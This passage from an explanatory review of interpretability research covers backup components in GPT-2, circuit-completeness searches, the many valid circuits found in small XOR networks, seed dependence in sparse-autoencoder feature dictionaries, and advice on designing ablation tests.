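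This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other 133 heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method was detecting backups for the name movers rather than a general response to damage. The method needs only a few runs per component instead of one for every combination, but someone has to identify the main components first.

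Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why the usual search for circuits finds only part of an "or", where either of two connections is enough. Many such searches remove connections one by one and discard those whose removal makes no difference. The search discards the first connection because the second still works, then keeps the second because it has become necessary. The order of the search therefore decides which connection appears in the explanation.

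The reverse search starts from an altered sentence, such as one in which Alice gives the drink, and restores the original activity one connection at a time. Restoring either half of an "or" is enough to change the output, so this search finds both. But it can miss connections that work only together, because restoring one of them has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the results:

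| Found by removal | Found by restoration | Relation to the other connections |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | all are necessary ("and") |
| no | yes | any one is enough ("or") |
| yes | yes | their effects add up |

The classification works only if the two searches are about equally strict. Otherwise, a connection could be missing from one list just because that search kept fewer connections. Across 30 random seeds, circuits found by combining the two searches also varied less than circuits found by removal alone. The seeds affect the search, not the network's training, so some of the variation between published circuits may come from the search method.

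In GPT-2 small, the "or" connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, while the "and" connections usually joined components with different functions. Most of the redundancy that Chen and colleagues found therefore comes from several components doing the same job, rather than from different ways of solving the task.

### Many valid explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether a network's behaviour has only one valid explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

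They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its units as logic gates that fit the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units whose activity corresponded to its steps. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

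None of the many small networks had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

The 85 circuits in the first network are not necessarily separate backups. Many of them probably overlap, and some may differ only by a unit that contributes nothing. Reproducing the right answers is also a weak requirement. A circuit that contains only one half of an "or" can meet it, for example, but would fail the completeness test. But the researchers found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

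It is unclear how far the result applies to large networks, which learn much richer tasks. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone. So a researcher who finds one circuit that explains a car classifier can't assume it is the only one, even within a single network trained from one seed.

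### A backup component is not a second view

A network can have backups even if it has learned only one view. Suppose a car classifier has two wheel detectors and no headlight detector. Removing one detector changes nothing, but the network fails when the wheels are hidden. Another classifier might have a single unit that responds to either wheels or headlights. It would recognise a car from either part but fail if that unit were removed.

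Allen-Zhu and Li's theory allows the first kind of network, because several units can learn the same view. A backup component is therefore evidence against the single-network claim only if it responds to a different view.

Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again to GPT-2's test texts, so that both names appeared twice. The model preferred "John" in 23.4% of these texts, compared with 0.7% of the originals and 0.4% of texts where the added sentence mentioned John instead. GPT-2 had many name movers, heads that could copy a name, but they did little to preserve its preference for Mary when the cue for choosing her name disappeared.

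### Feature dictionaries also depend on the seed

Testing the seed claim requires comparing what different networks have learned, but the tools for extracting features have random seeds of their own. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured how much this matters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of one model that turns texts into lists of numbers. Each autoencoder produces a dictionary of features, each with a direction in the model's activity. The researchers then trained the autoencoders again with another seed and counted how many features had a close match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

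| Features in the dictionary | Matched in the second dictionary |
|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% |

The model was the same throughout, so all the differences came from the dictionaries. Suppose a researcher used dictionaries of the largest size to compare two networks and could match only half of their features. This would be weak evidence that the networks had learned very different things, because two dictionaries of a single network would have matched only 54.5%. The networks themselves might account for just 4.5 points of the mismatch.

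Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the layer's activity in every run, so they weren't simply noise. Each dictionary divided that part up differently, just as two maps of the same field can have axes at different angles. Comparing the parts that groups of features cover may therefore be more reliable than matching individual features.

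Peng and colleagues also found that features that occur often are more likely to reappear in larger dictionaries. A difference between two networks is more credible if it involves a frequent feature and holds across several dictionaries of each network.

### Designing a better test

Researchers who suspect that a network has several views should remove cues in sets as well as singly. For a car with wheels, windows and headlights, they can test all eight combinations of visible parts. When there are too many combinations to test, they can remove the most important cue first and then measure the others again, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads. The same applies to the network's components, but removing cues and removing components need separate tests because they measure different kinds of redundancy.

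Knock-out tests should also present each cue alone, since removing a cue can't by itself show whether it is redundant or irrelevant. The choice of replacement for the removed part can affect the results, in language models as well as in images. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set heads to zero, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites several studies in which the replacement changed which components seemed important. A result is therefore more convincing if it holds for two different replacements.

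Finally, researchers should repeat the tests on networks trained with different seeds and report each network separately. Suppose half of the networks recognise cars only by their wheels and the other half only by their headlights. On average, hiding the wheels lowers the output by 1/2, and showing them alone raises it by 1/2. A network that gives half a point for each cue would get the same scores, so the average would not show the differences between networks that the seed claim predicts.

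Averaging over photographs can cause the same problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of a single task can share few connections and work poorly on one another's examples. Its method therefore groups examples that the model seems to process in similar ways, then looks for a circuit in each group. In a test of car classifiers, side views and front views would be natural groups to start with.
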